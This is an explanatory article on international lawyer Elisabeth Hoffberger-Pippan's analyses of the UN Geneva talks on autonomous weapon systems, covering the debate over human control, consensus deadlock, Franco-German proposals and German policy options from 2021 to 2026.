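# Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan on the prospects for binding international rules on military AI

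## Who Hoffberger-Pippan is and how the UN talks on autonomous weapons work

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan is an international lawyer who headed the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert group that drew up recommendations for the UN talks on weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Since 2021 she has published, mostly with co-authors, on whether states can agree on binding rules for such weapons and what they might do if they cannot. In April 2021 she and two colleagues thought a binding agreement in the UN's Geneva talks was unlikely, and they advised Germany to keep the talks moving with non-binding documents. By July 2022 she and two other colleagues judged that the talks had in effect failed, and they advised Germany to prepare for other forums. They still thought that rules would need the major powers' support to last.

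### Career and funding

Hoffberger-Pippan joined iPRAW and the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank, in 2020. According to her staff profile, PRIF's *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, she became head of the iPRAW project in October 2021, worked as an attachée at the Austrian foreign ministry in 2022, and moved to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) in 2023. *Taming the Lions* (Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs, 2023), an article on the arms industry's role in the debate, describes her work there as covering biological and chemical weapons as well as military AI. A European Forum Alpbach speaker page, *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, still listed her as a senior researcher at PRIF in 2025, and there is no public sign that she has moved since.

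The German Foreign Office, which leads Germany's delegation to the Geneva talks, funded iPRAW. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) disclose both facts in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* and call the panel independent. That paper and its successor, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), both end with advice to the German government, so many of her judgements concern the fairly narrow question of what Germany could usefully do next. Despite the funding, she and her co-authors complained in 2022 that Germany, unlike France, had no national position on autonomous weapons, and they suspected that differences between the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry were one reason.

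### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a "weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", and this definition is the usual starting point. Once a person has activated it, such a system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone that steers itself to an area where a pilot then picks the target does not meet the definition.

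Dahlmann and colleagues explained why a formula about functions suits the problem. Negotiators of earlier bans, such as the one on cluster munitions, could name a category of weapon, but autonomous functions do not fit a single category because they can appear on very different platforms or in a network of several. A definition by technology would work little better, since the technology will change and "artificial intelligence" is itself a vague term.

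The Red Cross formula is broad enough to cover weapons already in service. Dahlmann and colleagues gave the example of MANTIS, a German short-range air-defence system that can operate without human intervention in one of its modes. They thought that MANTIS remains under sufficient human control in many settings, even in that mode. A person decides in advance what such close-range defences will target, and the weapons work only within narrow limits. Dahlmann and colleagues therefore saw no need to ban every weapon that counts as an AWS under the formula. CAIML's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), the announcement of an online panel at which Hoffberger-Pippan spoke, also lists loitering munitions among the deployed weapons with autonomous features. These munitions circle over an area until a target appears.

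States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Most supported the Red Cross wording in 2022, according to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, but China wanted to count only systems that can change or widen their own mission, which would exclude nearly all existing systems.

Military AI includes more than autonomous weapons. Software that supports a human decision by sorting sensor data or suggesting targets falls outside the definition as long as a person makes the choice. Dahlmann and colleagues did not want to restrict such support, provided that human understanding still plays a large enough part when a weapon is used. They warned that individually harmless assistance tools can combine with automated steps in target selection until humans are no longer in control.

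Diplomats also discuss the two subjects separately. The Geneva talks deal only with AWS. States discuss military AI more broadly elsewhere, such as at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, and under a 2024 General Assembly resolution that excludes AWS. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) think states may be missing a chance to align the two discussions. Their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is based on confidential interviews with state representatives and others. As things stand, a treaty on AWS would probably not cover decision-support software.

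### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the convention in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. It applies two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, to specific weapons. These rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

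The convention itself is a framework, and the detailed rules stand in protocols that states join separately. There are five:

- Protocol I, on weapons that injure by fragments invisible to X-rays
- Protocol II, on mines and booby traps
- Protocol III, on incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV, on blinding lasers
- Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war

A protocol on AWS would be the sixth. Eleven states, Argentina and the Philippines among them, submitted a "Draft Protocol VI" in 2022.

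The parties to the CCW took up AWS in 2013, after a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". At the suggestion of Brazil and France, they held meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017.

Every party to the CCW may sit in the GGE, although its name suggests a small panel of specialists. There were 128 parties by 2025. States that have signed the convention without ratifying it may take part and speak, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend. In 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that about eighty states attended in practice. The delegates speak for their governments, and only the parties take decisions.

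The GGE cannot make law. It discusses possible elements of an instrument and reports to the parties, who meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. To create a protocol, the parties would have to open negotiations and agree on a text, and each state would then decide whether to join. The parties' 2023 mandate required the GGE to finish by the end of 2026, in time for the Seventh Review Conference to decide what came next.

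The parties decide by consensus at each of these stages. A text passes if no party expressly objects, so a reluctant government can let it through by staying silent. But a single government can block a paragraph, or the whole report, by objecting to it.

Boulanin recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a SIPRI yearbook chapter, that many delegations wanted the December 2021 review conference to adopt a political commitment on AWS. Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft text, and the GGE could not adopt a report of any substance. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, turned the draft into a summary under his sole responsibility, which committed no state to anything. That left the review conference little to build on except a proposal for a new mandate. Sixteen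 states, including Germany, then condemned the abuse of consensus in a joint statement that did not name Russia. In 2022 the GGE adopted a report, but only after delegations had cut most of its substance.

Some of the officials who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac defend the consensus rule because they regard a text that nobody opposed as more legitimate than one passed by majority vote. Many also want support from the states most likely to acquire AWS, and they mention China, India, Russia and the United States. A veto gives such states a reason to attend. Other officials said that the rule leads to deadlock and stops the forum from doing its job, which is hard to dispute given the record of 2021 and 2022.

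### The guiding principles and the dispute over new law

In 2019, the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles. Among other things, they affirm that IHL applies to all weapon systems, including AWS, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They also call for interaction between humans and machines that keeps the use of AWS within international law. The principles don't specify how much human influence this requires, and iPRAW tried to fill that gap with its own account of human control.

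The principles are not legally binding, and the GGE adopted them without deciding whether a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law should follow. Dahlmann and colleagues counted them as one part of the "normative and operational framework" that the GGE had to develop. They described that framework as a preliminary stage to a binding protocol, but not every government saw it that way.

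The dispute over form stems from a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. IHL already obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions, such as calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Boulanin sorts the ten written proposals that states submitted to the GGE in 2022 by their position on this question. Britain, Russia and a group around the United States assumed that IHL is enough, so they proposed voluntary measures to help states comply with it. The others considered new limits necessary. Several of them, including Chile, Mexico and the Non-Aligned Movement, expressly asked for a binding instrument, while China and a group of European states that included Germany called for prohibitions and regulations without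 insisting on a treaty.

### The options for rules

A treaty or protocol is legally binding, so a state that joins breaks international law if it ignores its duties under it. A state that breaks a commitment in a non-binding instrument, such as a political declaration or a code of conduct, faces criticism but violates no legal duty created by that text. But a treaty can merely restate IHL without adding new duties. The policymakers Blanchard and Goussac interviewed still saw a binding instrument as the output with the greatest impact, though some cautioned that much depends on its scope and enforcement.

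The options differ in who can stop them and whom they oblige:

| Option | Who can block it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any party to the CCW | States that join the protocol |
| Treaty made elsewhere | No single state, unless the participants choose consensus | States that join the treaty |
| Two-tier approach | Depends on the instrument that contains it | Depends on the instrument that contains it |
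| Non-binding instrument | Any party, inside the CCW; outside it, no state can stop others from endorsing a text | No state legally; endorsing states make a political commitment |
| General Assembly resolution | No single state, because a majority decides | No state legally |

A treaty made elsewhere would have two well-known precedents. Like-minded governments and campaigners produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines through the Ottawa process, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions through a similar effort that began in Oslo. States could also negotiate a treaty under the General Assembly, where a majority can take the decisions. In any of these settings, an opponent has no veto, but it can avoid the treaty's duties by not joining. Holdouts sometimes change position. Britain's decision to support the draft cluster-munitions text, for example, helped bring in other states that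 held stockpiles.

The two-tier approach concerns the content of the rules. It would prohibit AWS that would be unlawful in all circumstances and set limits and requirements for all others. States could write it into a protocol, a separate treaty or a mere declaration, and France and Germany proposed a version of it in 2021. Boulanin reports that by 2022 most states could accept it as one way forward. Even the United States, which preferred a document on good practices, said that such a document and the two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible, though it thought it was too early to decide the legal form. Disagreement remained over which AWS to prohibit. Some governments wanted only to spell out what IHL already forbids, while the ICRC and states such as Argentina wanted to prohibit AWS that target people.

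Non-binding texts include the US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and the Blueprint for Action adopted by participants at the 2024 REAIM summit, which commits them to little beyond further discussion. Organisers can avoid a veto by choosing whom to invite (Russia was not invited to the REAIM summits of 2023 and 2024), but fewer states then take part. Non-binding texts also include guidance on how existing law applies to AWS, similar to the expert manuals on naval and cyber warfare. Such guidance creates no duties directly, but over time it can contribute to customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Officials disagreed about declarations in particular. Some saw them as groundwork for a later treaty, while several warned that governments may decide that declarations are enough.

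A General Assembly resolution has the widest reach, since nearly every state has a vote. The Assembly can request reports, convene consultations and put political pressure on the Geneva talks. It passed its first resolution on AWS in 2023. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee. In their 2022 paper, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that the committee normally adopts its resolutions unanimously, as the GGE does, so states that disagreed could block a decision there. This needs correcting, because although governments often seek unanimity in the committee, no rule requires it, and a state that objects can call for a vote but can be outvoted.

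## 2021: a rule based on human control, and doubts about a treaty

By 2021 most governments agreed that people must keep a decisive role when armed forces decide to kill, but they had not settled what that role should be in practice. Dahlmann and colleagues gave this gap as one reason the Geneva talks had stalled. The gap also held up national rules, because states preferred to wait for an international agreement. In their April 2021 paper, Dahlmann and colleagues proposed making human control itself the rule, although they doubted that states would put it into a treaty.

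### A rule about decisions

AWS, unlike cluster munitions, do not form a single category of weapon. The authors therefore wanted rules for how armed forces decide to use a weapon, rather than limits on a weapon's number or range. Campaigns for humanitarian disarmament had often looked at how armed forces use a weapon, but the authors thought a rule about the interaction of humans and machines was new. They expected conceptual difficulties but did not think them insurmountable.

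In a 2019 statement to the GGE, before Hoffberger-Pippan joined the panel, iPRAW gave an example of why a weapon's function is a poor guide to the human control it needs. Two systems both select and attack targets without human intervention, but one only intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could provide enough control over the interceptor. Before the second system returns fire, someone has to understand the situation at the source of the attack and make a legal judgement about it. A definition of autonomy would treat the two systems alike, so iPRAW urged states to describe minimum requirements for human control. It called attempts to separate automation from autonomy a potential distraction.

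A ban on categories of weapons would also do little to prevent the gradual loss of control that Dahlmann and colleagues feared from harmless assistance systems. Suppose one program filters sensor data, a second picks out likely targets and a third ranks them. An officer still approves the attack, but software has already made most of the choices. None of the programs is a weapon, so a list of prohibited weapons would not cover the combination. A duty of human control could cover it if states applied the duty to the whole process and not only to the weapon at the end.

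### The legal and ethical case

The authors acknowledged that no treaty laid down a duty of human control, although the idea had come up in earlier discussions of chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. They thought one could derive such a duty, at least indirectly, from the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

In a fast-changing situation, these duties require legal judgements that depend on context. The authors held that machines could not understand that context, though they could help people by collecting and preparing data. An armed force that wants to obey the law would therefore have to keep a person in a position to make the judgements.

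This derivation depends on a premise about what machines can do that may not always hold. Trumbull (2024), a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, argued in *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* that a weapon able to distinguish consistently between civilians and combatants would raise little concern under IHL. Trumbull added that even a weapon without that ability could be lawful in some places, such as outside densely populated areas. The authors could accept the second point, because they too thought that the necessary control varies with the setting. The first point is a more serious problem for their argument, at least on distinction.

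They also had arguments that depend less on the machine's performance, including one about responsibility. Some experts see no gap in responsibility, because military commanders answer for the lawfulness of any attack they order, whether or not they use an AWS. Dahlmann and colleagues replied that holding commanders responsible makes sense only if they could foresee the weapon's effects. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, since the International Criminal Court normally requires proof of intent and knowledge.

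The ethical argument is that an attack should weigh on someone's conscience, and that a machine violates human dignity if it reduces the person targeted to a data point. A utilitarian would look only at results and could accept the violation if it saved many lives. The authors gave weight to the argument from dignity and noted that such reasoning is common in German case law. They concluded that AWS would probably not be an option for the German armed forces if one accepts this argument and also assumes that too much automation in target selection violates dignity.

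Commanders also have a purely military interest in control. They need to direct the effects of an attack to achieve their mission, and they do not want a weapon's unforeseen actions to escalate a conflict.

Hoffberger-Pippan addressed the legal question in a 38-page article she wrote alone for the *Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law*, "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Control: Politically Desired or also Legally Required?" PRIF lists it among her 2021 publications.

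### What human control requires

A duty of human control is of little use unless soldiers and engineers know what it requires. The non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to stress that a person's involvement must have a certain quality. In its view, an officer who merely approves an attack after receiving automatically filtered information has not really taken part in the decision. Critics replied that military decision-makers already receive a great deal of filtered information. Dahlmann and colleagues agreed that any realistic account must allow for this, but did not think it was a reason to reject the idea.

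The ICRC asked that the last human decision be somewhat close in time and space to the weapon's effect, and that the user be able to predict the weapon's actions. iPRAW built on this and reduced human control to two elements. At least one person must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Designers must make both possible when they develop the weapon ("control by design"), and its users must be able to do both during an operation ("control in use").

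iPRAW had explained the first element in some detail in 2019. An operator has to follow what is happening around the target, because civilians may enter the area or a combatant may surrender. The operator must also watch the system itself, in order to notice a malfunction or a hacking attack before it does serious damage. None of this requires an understanding of the software, but the interface must let the operator see why the system produced a particular result. If something fails, the system should stop using force immediately and make clear what it needs from the operator.

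Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate can also help. iPRAW called this "boxed autonomy" and cautioned against expecting too much of it. Such limits contain the harm a weapon might do, but they do not make the weapon more predictable.

How closely a person must supervise a weapon depends on the operation. Dahlmann and colleagues named three factors that affect one another: the parameters of the attack, such as its target and duration; the target's surroundings; and the interaction between human and machine. If a weapon operates for days over a large area and its attacks could harm civilians, people need to be closely involved so they can react to unforeseen events and revise their legal assessment.

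The authors compared a weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a land border. They thought the first could probably be supervised less closely, and their three factors explain why. At sea, the target is an object that is fairly easy to specify, and few civilians are usually nearby. At a border, the targets are people, and those who approach may include refugees, farmers, and combatants who are wounded or trying to surrender. The border weapon may also operate for weeks, during which the situation can change many times. Both systems could count as AWS under the ICRC's definition, but a rule based on human control would be much stricter for the second.

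The drawback of this flexibility, as the authors admitted, is that no single definition fits every use. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance because inspecting a weapon, unlike counting missiles, cannot show whether its operators will understand the situation in which they use it. Trumbull argued that military secrecy would also make it hard for a state to prove that its weapon met the terms of an expansive treaty.

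### The proposed instrument

The authors suggested that a regulation within the CCW could set out a general duty of human control. It would sharply limit the use of autonomous functions and in effect prohibit any AWS without sufficient human control. States could use collections of best practices and other non-binding documents to work out how much control each setting requires. They can revise such documents as technology changes without renegotiating a treaty.

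iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), which also appears in Hoffberger-Pippan's list of publications, followed the same approach. It divided the work on a framework into the challenges that a regulation must address, the human element at its core, and the elements of the framework itself.

The CCW already had a model for such an instrument in Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, which has a non-binding technical annex of suggested best practice. Trumbull recommended the same format for AWS, with an annex that could cover limits on the area and duration of a weapon's use, or mechanisms by which it deactivates or destroys itself.

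### The forecast and the choices for Germany

Dahlmann and colleagues thought it "rather unlikely" that the talks would produce a new protocol, partly because the United States and Russia opposed one. They expected other NATO members, and presumably China, to reject binding rules too. Under the consensus rule, any one of these states could block a protocol.

Among the opponents, Russia and China had both accepted in principle that human control is indispensable. But Russia wanted each state to work out the details for itself and saw no point in universal standards. The authors doubted whether China would keep to the principle, given its ambitions for military AI.

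The United States rejected the term "human control", which it took to mean direct manual intervention that could get in the way of an operation. It preferred "appropriate human judgment". Its priority was that a weapon carry out the commander's intention, and it held that autonomous functions may help with this. The authors saw the American approach most clearly in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the data of all the US armed services and use AI to warn of threats and propose responses. They wrote that automation was a means rather than the goal of this plan, but that the plan left human decisions a far smaller role than existing command concepts did.

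They saw three choices for Germany. One was to promote a binding treaty outside the CCW, without the states that opposed one. They thought this would waste the chance to use common rules to slow an arms race at least a little, since China, Russia and the United States were most likely to drive it.

Germany could also accept the deadlock and do without international rules. The authors rejected this option because Germany needed a common standard with its allies anyway. Their main example was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a German, French and Spanish project to develop new combat aircraft and accompanying drones. The authors thought the three governments could not develop the system further until they agreed on limits to its autonomous functions, which they had not yet done. The draft rules of the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research and development in the EU,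 excluded weapons that undermine human control, but nobody had settled the criteria for checking this. In a joint NATO mission, the United States might carry out highly automated operations that Germany considered legally or ethically problematic.

The authors favoured the remaining choice, reviving the Geneva talks through less contentious steps. Germany could promote non-binding documents and help spell out the guiding principles, in keeping with its role as a mediator in other fields. They hoped such texts would make it easier to win support and concessions from the United States, Russia and China.

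They also suggested steps Germany could take at home. The Bundestag, the German parliament, had not found a majority for a ban on AWS, because several parties thought a clear definition was lacking or did not want to restrict technology too early. A requirement of human control seemed to have cross-party support, so the authors thought parliament could endorse that instead. The armed forces needed to decide how to reconcile human control with the possible need to fight at machine speed, and what Germany should do if an attacker accepted more automation than Germany did. The authors did not resolve this dilemma, but they insisted that legal and ethical limits would still matter in such a war.

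Germany acted along the lines of the third choice. Five months later, France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) confirmed the CCW as the right forum and built on the eleven guiding principles. It combined general norms with a compilation of measures for states to carry out nationally, much as the authors had suggested. The outline does not cite their paper, so the similarity may only reflect ideas already common among delegations.

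The outline was weaker than their proposal in some respects. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside human command and control, and keep "appropriate/sufficient human control" over other lethal weapons with autonomous features. The outline did not specify whether these commitments should be legally binding. Its operational part called for testing, training and human approval of any substantial change to a weapon's mission. But it required a way to deactivate the weapon only where technically feasible, whereas iPRAW considered the ability to intervene one of the two elements of control.

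Softer texts did not win Russia's support that year, since it opposed even a draft political commitment. The paper's forecast about a protocol had been sound, but it had overestimated what a change of form could achieve.

### Is human control too contested for a treaty?

Some governments object to the content of the proposed duty as well as its legal form. Trumbull reports that the United States and a minority of other states consider "meaningful human control" too vague. They also consider it misleading, because it suggests physical control, and inconsistent with how armed forces use existing weapons. Arguably nobody "controls" an anti-vehicle mine, for example, once soldiers have laid it. Trumbull adds that the GGE found it very difficult to identify how much human involvement the use of force requires, and what kind.

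Dahlmann and colleagues gave a good answer to the complaint about physical control in their 2021 paper. Neither they nor the German delegation, whose definition they described, required anyone to steer the weapon directly. A person needs sufficient understanding and some possibility of intervening. Mines are a harder case, since usually nobody can stop one from exploding once a civilian vehicle approaches. A duty of human control would either need an exception for such weapons or restrict some that armed forces already use.

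As for vagueness, the authors' design does not depend on a complete definition. States would agree on the general duty and leave the details to documents that can vary by setting. Trumbull conceded that IHL often works this way. It requires "all feasible precautions" and prohibits "superfluous injury", and states have some discretion in applying these terms until practice makes them clearer. He thought such ambiguity could even suit states with advanced armed forces.

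The difference over wording was also smaller than it looked. Dahlmann and colleagues found broad agreement among states that someone must be able to foresee a weapon's actions and that those actions must be attributable to its users. In October 2022 the United States joined many other states in a General Assembly statement, which Trumbull quotes, on the need for humans to exert "control, judgement and involvement" in the use of weapons.

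Trumbull himself preferred a treaty that concentrates on procedures such as weapons reviews, testing and training. It would create new duties for the United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel, none of which has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons. But he recognised that many states would refuse a treaty with procedures alone, for fear of legitimising AWS, and that most would insist on a positive duty or a prohibition. iPRAW had likewise told the GGE in 2019 that national weapons reviews were not enough.

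By the summer of 2026 the GGE's draft report had combined the rival terms in a requirement of "human judgement and control", with specific measures to implement it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but wanted further prohibitions, especially on AWS that target people. The draft lacked consensus, and according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the GGE adopted a heavily watered-down report in September. In November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status, after Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Many states could work with the draft's formula for human control, but the dispute over binding law, on which the authors had based their 2021 forecast, remained.

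## 2022: the Geneva talks stall and other forums come into view

The CCW review conference of December 2021 ended without any rules on AWS. The parties could agree only on ten more days of GGE meetings in 2022, as Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. They told the group to consider proposals and possible measures, using the existing protocols as one example, but not to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to seek a binding instrument outside the CCW.

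Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. In June 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) published *Das Scheitern der VN-Expertengespräche zu Autonomen Waffensystemen*, whose title declared that the talks had failed. They wrote that tensions between the great powers had already caused the talks to fail in practice, and that Germany needed a strategy for the time after the GGE. The English version followed in July.

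### The sessions of March and July

The authors wrote that Russia had boycotted the GGE's March session, but they also described how it used the meeting to justify the invasion and how many delegates walked out during its closing remarks, so "boycott" is a loose description. According to Boulanin, the Russian delegation attended but asked for a postponement, partly because Western sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day meeting, delegates were still arguing about whether and how to hold it. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, then made the session informal, so the usual rules of procedure no longer applied. The other delegations discussed their written proposals while Russia mostly stayed silent.

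The authors thought it very likely that the GGE would be declared a failure after its July session. But Russia sent a full delegation in July, and the session went ahead formally. Damico's draft report covered limits on AWS, the human involvement that IHL requires, and state responsibility. Boulanin describes the debate on it as intense but generally constructive. Russia, however, used up much of the time with procedural objections, often about civil society participation, and Cuba and India sometimes joined in. The adopted report recommended little more than that states "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023.

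The GGE therefore survived and was still meeting in 2026. The paper was wrong about its formal end, but right that it could not agree on rules while Russia objected.

### What divided the governments

The war contributed to the stall, but the authors thought that substantive disagreements had ruled out a quick agreement even before the invasion. One was over China's narrow definition of AWS. China said it supported regulation, but the authors doubted that it really wanted to submit to rules, since it was spending heavily on its armed forces and wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Another group of states saw no need for a definition and preferred to discuss how humans and machines interact.

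The dispute over "human control" and the American term "human judgment" was also practical. The authors wrote that the United States wanted to control a weapon's effects, while supporters of human control wanted control over the weapon itself. Suppose a munition reliably destroys only tanks, but nobody can call it back after launch. A commander could claim to control its effects, but supporters of human control would want a way to intervene.

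The authors saw the arms race between the United States, Russia and China as a further obstacle, and the conflict between Russia and NATO as the most serious tension. Russia called human control indispensable but rejected any new law. Careful drafting might have settled the disputes over definitions and human control, but it could not overcome Russia's refusal.

### The Franco-German proposal

France and Germany had proposed treating two groups of AWS differently. The French defence ministry's ethics committee had published a similar opinion in April 2021. According to the FCAS Forum, an expert panel on the responsible use of technology in the FCAS combat aircraft project, the committee wanted France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and set conditions for partially autonomous ones. France and Germany submitted a joint paper to the GGE in June 2021.

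Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues explained that a fully autonomous lethal weapon can select a target and start an attack without human intervention, and can also change its own strategic mission. France and Germany wanted to ban such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within a framework that its operators have set, but cannot make decisions beyond it. France and Germany wanted to regulate these weapons so that armed forces use them only in line with legal and ethical principles. A munition that searches an assigned area for enemy radars and attacks them would belong to the regulated group.

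The proposed ban was very narrow because it depended on a weapon's ability to change its mission, which is also the core of the Chinese definition that the authors criticised. But France and Germany also wanted rules for the remaining weapons, whereas China's definition would leave them out altogether. Nearly all the practical effect of the Franco-German proposal would therefore have come from its second tier.

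The two governments later joined a broader European proposal, in which Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) set out a possible structure for the GGE's recommendations. Minor (2023), in *Laws for LAWS*, summarises it as recognising a prohibition of AWS that do not comply with IHL and regulating the others. That version could cover indiscriminate weapons with a fixed mission, but IHL already prohibits such weapons, so the prohibition would mainly confirm existing law.

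Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors objected to the word "lethal" in the Franco-German proposal because non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering to combatants and civilians, and because the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is hard to draw. Boulanin explains that lethality depends on a weapon's use and effects, not its design. The GGE's own mandate contains the word, so France and Germany were partly following the terms of the talks. But France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development of* (2021) went further and expressly excluded "non-lethal" systems with autonomous features. Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors advised Germany to include these systems in its national position.

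### A German position

Germany did not yet have such a position. Its 2018 AI strategy dealt only superficially with military uses. IFSH's *Internationale Beratungen über autonome Waffen gehen in die nächste Runde* (2021) found one clear commitment, in the 2021 coalition agreement between the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats. In the passage it quotes, the parties rejected lethal AWS that are completely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them.

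The commitment was narrower than the previous coalition's. The earlier agreement, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), rejected autonomous weapons "beyond the control of humans" without the qualifiers "lethal" and "completely". Campaigners also noticed that the new text did not mention a binding treaty. They recalled in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action on Autonomous Weapons* that the Social Democrat Kevin Kühnert and the Green politician Katja Keul had both promised during the election campaign to support a binding ban.

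The authors saw two reasons for Germany's hesitation besides possible differences between the ministries. Germany wanted to coordinate with partners such as the United States, France and the Netherlands before acting, and it seemed to be waiting to see how the war developed. The authors suggested that the Defence Ministry draw up a position with the Foreign Office.

They argued that the position should adopt the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons and set out how much human control different situations require. In a city, a person could be obliged to monitor an AWS and intervene if necessary. Intervention would matter less for autonomous submarines. The authors did not explain the contrast, but it fits iPRAW's view that the necessary control depends on the setting. The need for intervention may also vary among submarines, since one that hunts other submarines will rarely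 meet civilians, while one that attacks ships on the surface may have to tell a warship from a ferry.

The authors also wanted Germany to recognise the military benefits of autonomy, including speed, accurate targeting and the protection of a country's own soldiers. Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz had promised to spend more than two percent of GDP on defence every year and announced a special fund of €100 billion. The authors expected the money to boost FCAS, parts of which would have autonomous functions. They saw no conflict with the coalition's promise because the project's expert panel was working on what human control should mean in practice. They also thought that data analysis software might save personnel. Such software is not an AWS, but they believed it raised similar questions.

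The 2022 paper asked for a clear commitment to military research and development. This was a change of emphasis from the 2021 paper, in which Hoffberger-Pippan and other co-authors had concluded that autonomous weapon systems would probably not be an option for Germany if one accepted the argument from human dignity. Both papers are joint work, so it is hard to tell how far her own view had moved.

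Others in Germany made a similar case for an official position. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argued in a paper that the lack of an official German position made it harder to set common standards with allies and develop systems such as FCAS. It also said that a clear position would increase Germany's influence in the CCW.

### NATO and the EU

The authors did not expect NATO to regulate AWS, because that lies outside its remit. They hoped that its members could settle some of their differences there and then take a stronger common line to the UN. NATO had published an AI strategy in autumn 2021 with six principles for responsible use:

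- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation

The authors thought these principles were relevant to AWS, but found very little in the strategy on how humans and machines interact. They expected more from a plan on autonomy that NATO was due to publish in autumn 2022. They were unsure whether the plan would mainly reflect the American position, which allowed more autonomy in weapons than some allies wanted. In March the United States had submitted a paper on good practices to the GGE, and Canada and Britain were the only other NATO members to sign it.

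Terminology was a problem inside NATO too. Since 2020, a working group of researchers had been studying how to put human control into practice, but its title contained "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States rejected. Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors suggested that the group consider other wording. They thought Germany could make agreement with the Americans easier by adopting "human control and judgement", which the ICRC had begun to use in 2021. The formula could help only if governments also agreed on what people should do. It proved useful, since a similar phrase appeared in the GGE's 2026 draft.

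NATO could also invite countries outside the alliance. Austria and Ireland, both active in Geneva, could join the discussion as members of NATO's Partnership for Peace. But NATO would choose its partners and leave many states out.

Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which other countries voluntarily adopt a European standard, as they thought had already happened in cybersecurity. The EU member states would first have to agree among themselves, and their views still differed, though only slightly according to the German version of the paper. The European Parliament had called for binding rules. The European Defence Fund would not finance lethal AWS without meaningful human control, but member states could still pay for them from their national budgets.

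The authors were also interested in Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), under which 25 EU states develop military equipment together. Germany and nine other states were working on an unmanned ground vehicle in a project led by Estonia, and Portugal was leading work on an unmanned anti-submarine system that uses AI. It was unclear from public information how autonomous these systems would be. The authors thought that studying them more closely could show how people and machines work together in practice and inform the debates in NATO and the UN.

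They did not think regional organisations could settle the question, least of all in an inclusive way. Neither NATO nor the EU could bind Russia or China.

### The First Committee and the General Assembly

The authors saw two UN bodies as realistic alternatives to the GGE. They expected a group of Latin American, African and Asian states, known as the G13, to take the subject to the First Committee. They believed, wrongly, that dissenting states could block a resolution there. The German original makes the same claim, so it is not a translation error. They thought the committee's preparatory work might still advance the discussion in the General Assembly or lead the Assembly, which decides by majority, to pass a resolution itself.

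Under Rule 125 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, its committees decide by a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. The First Committee has outvoted major powers under this rule. In October 2016 it voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. States adopted the treaty the following year. In 2023 the committee adopted its first resolution on AWS, although Russia voted against it.

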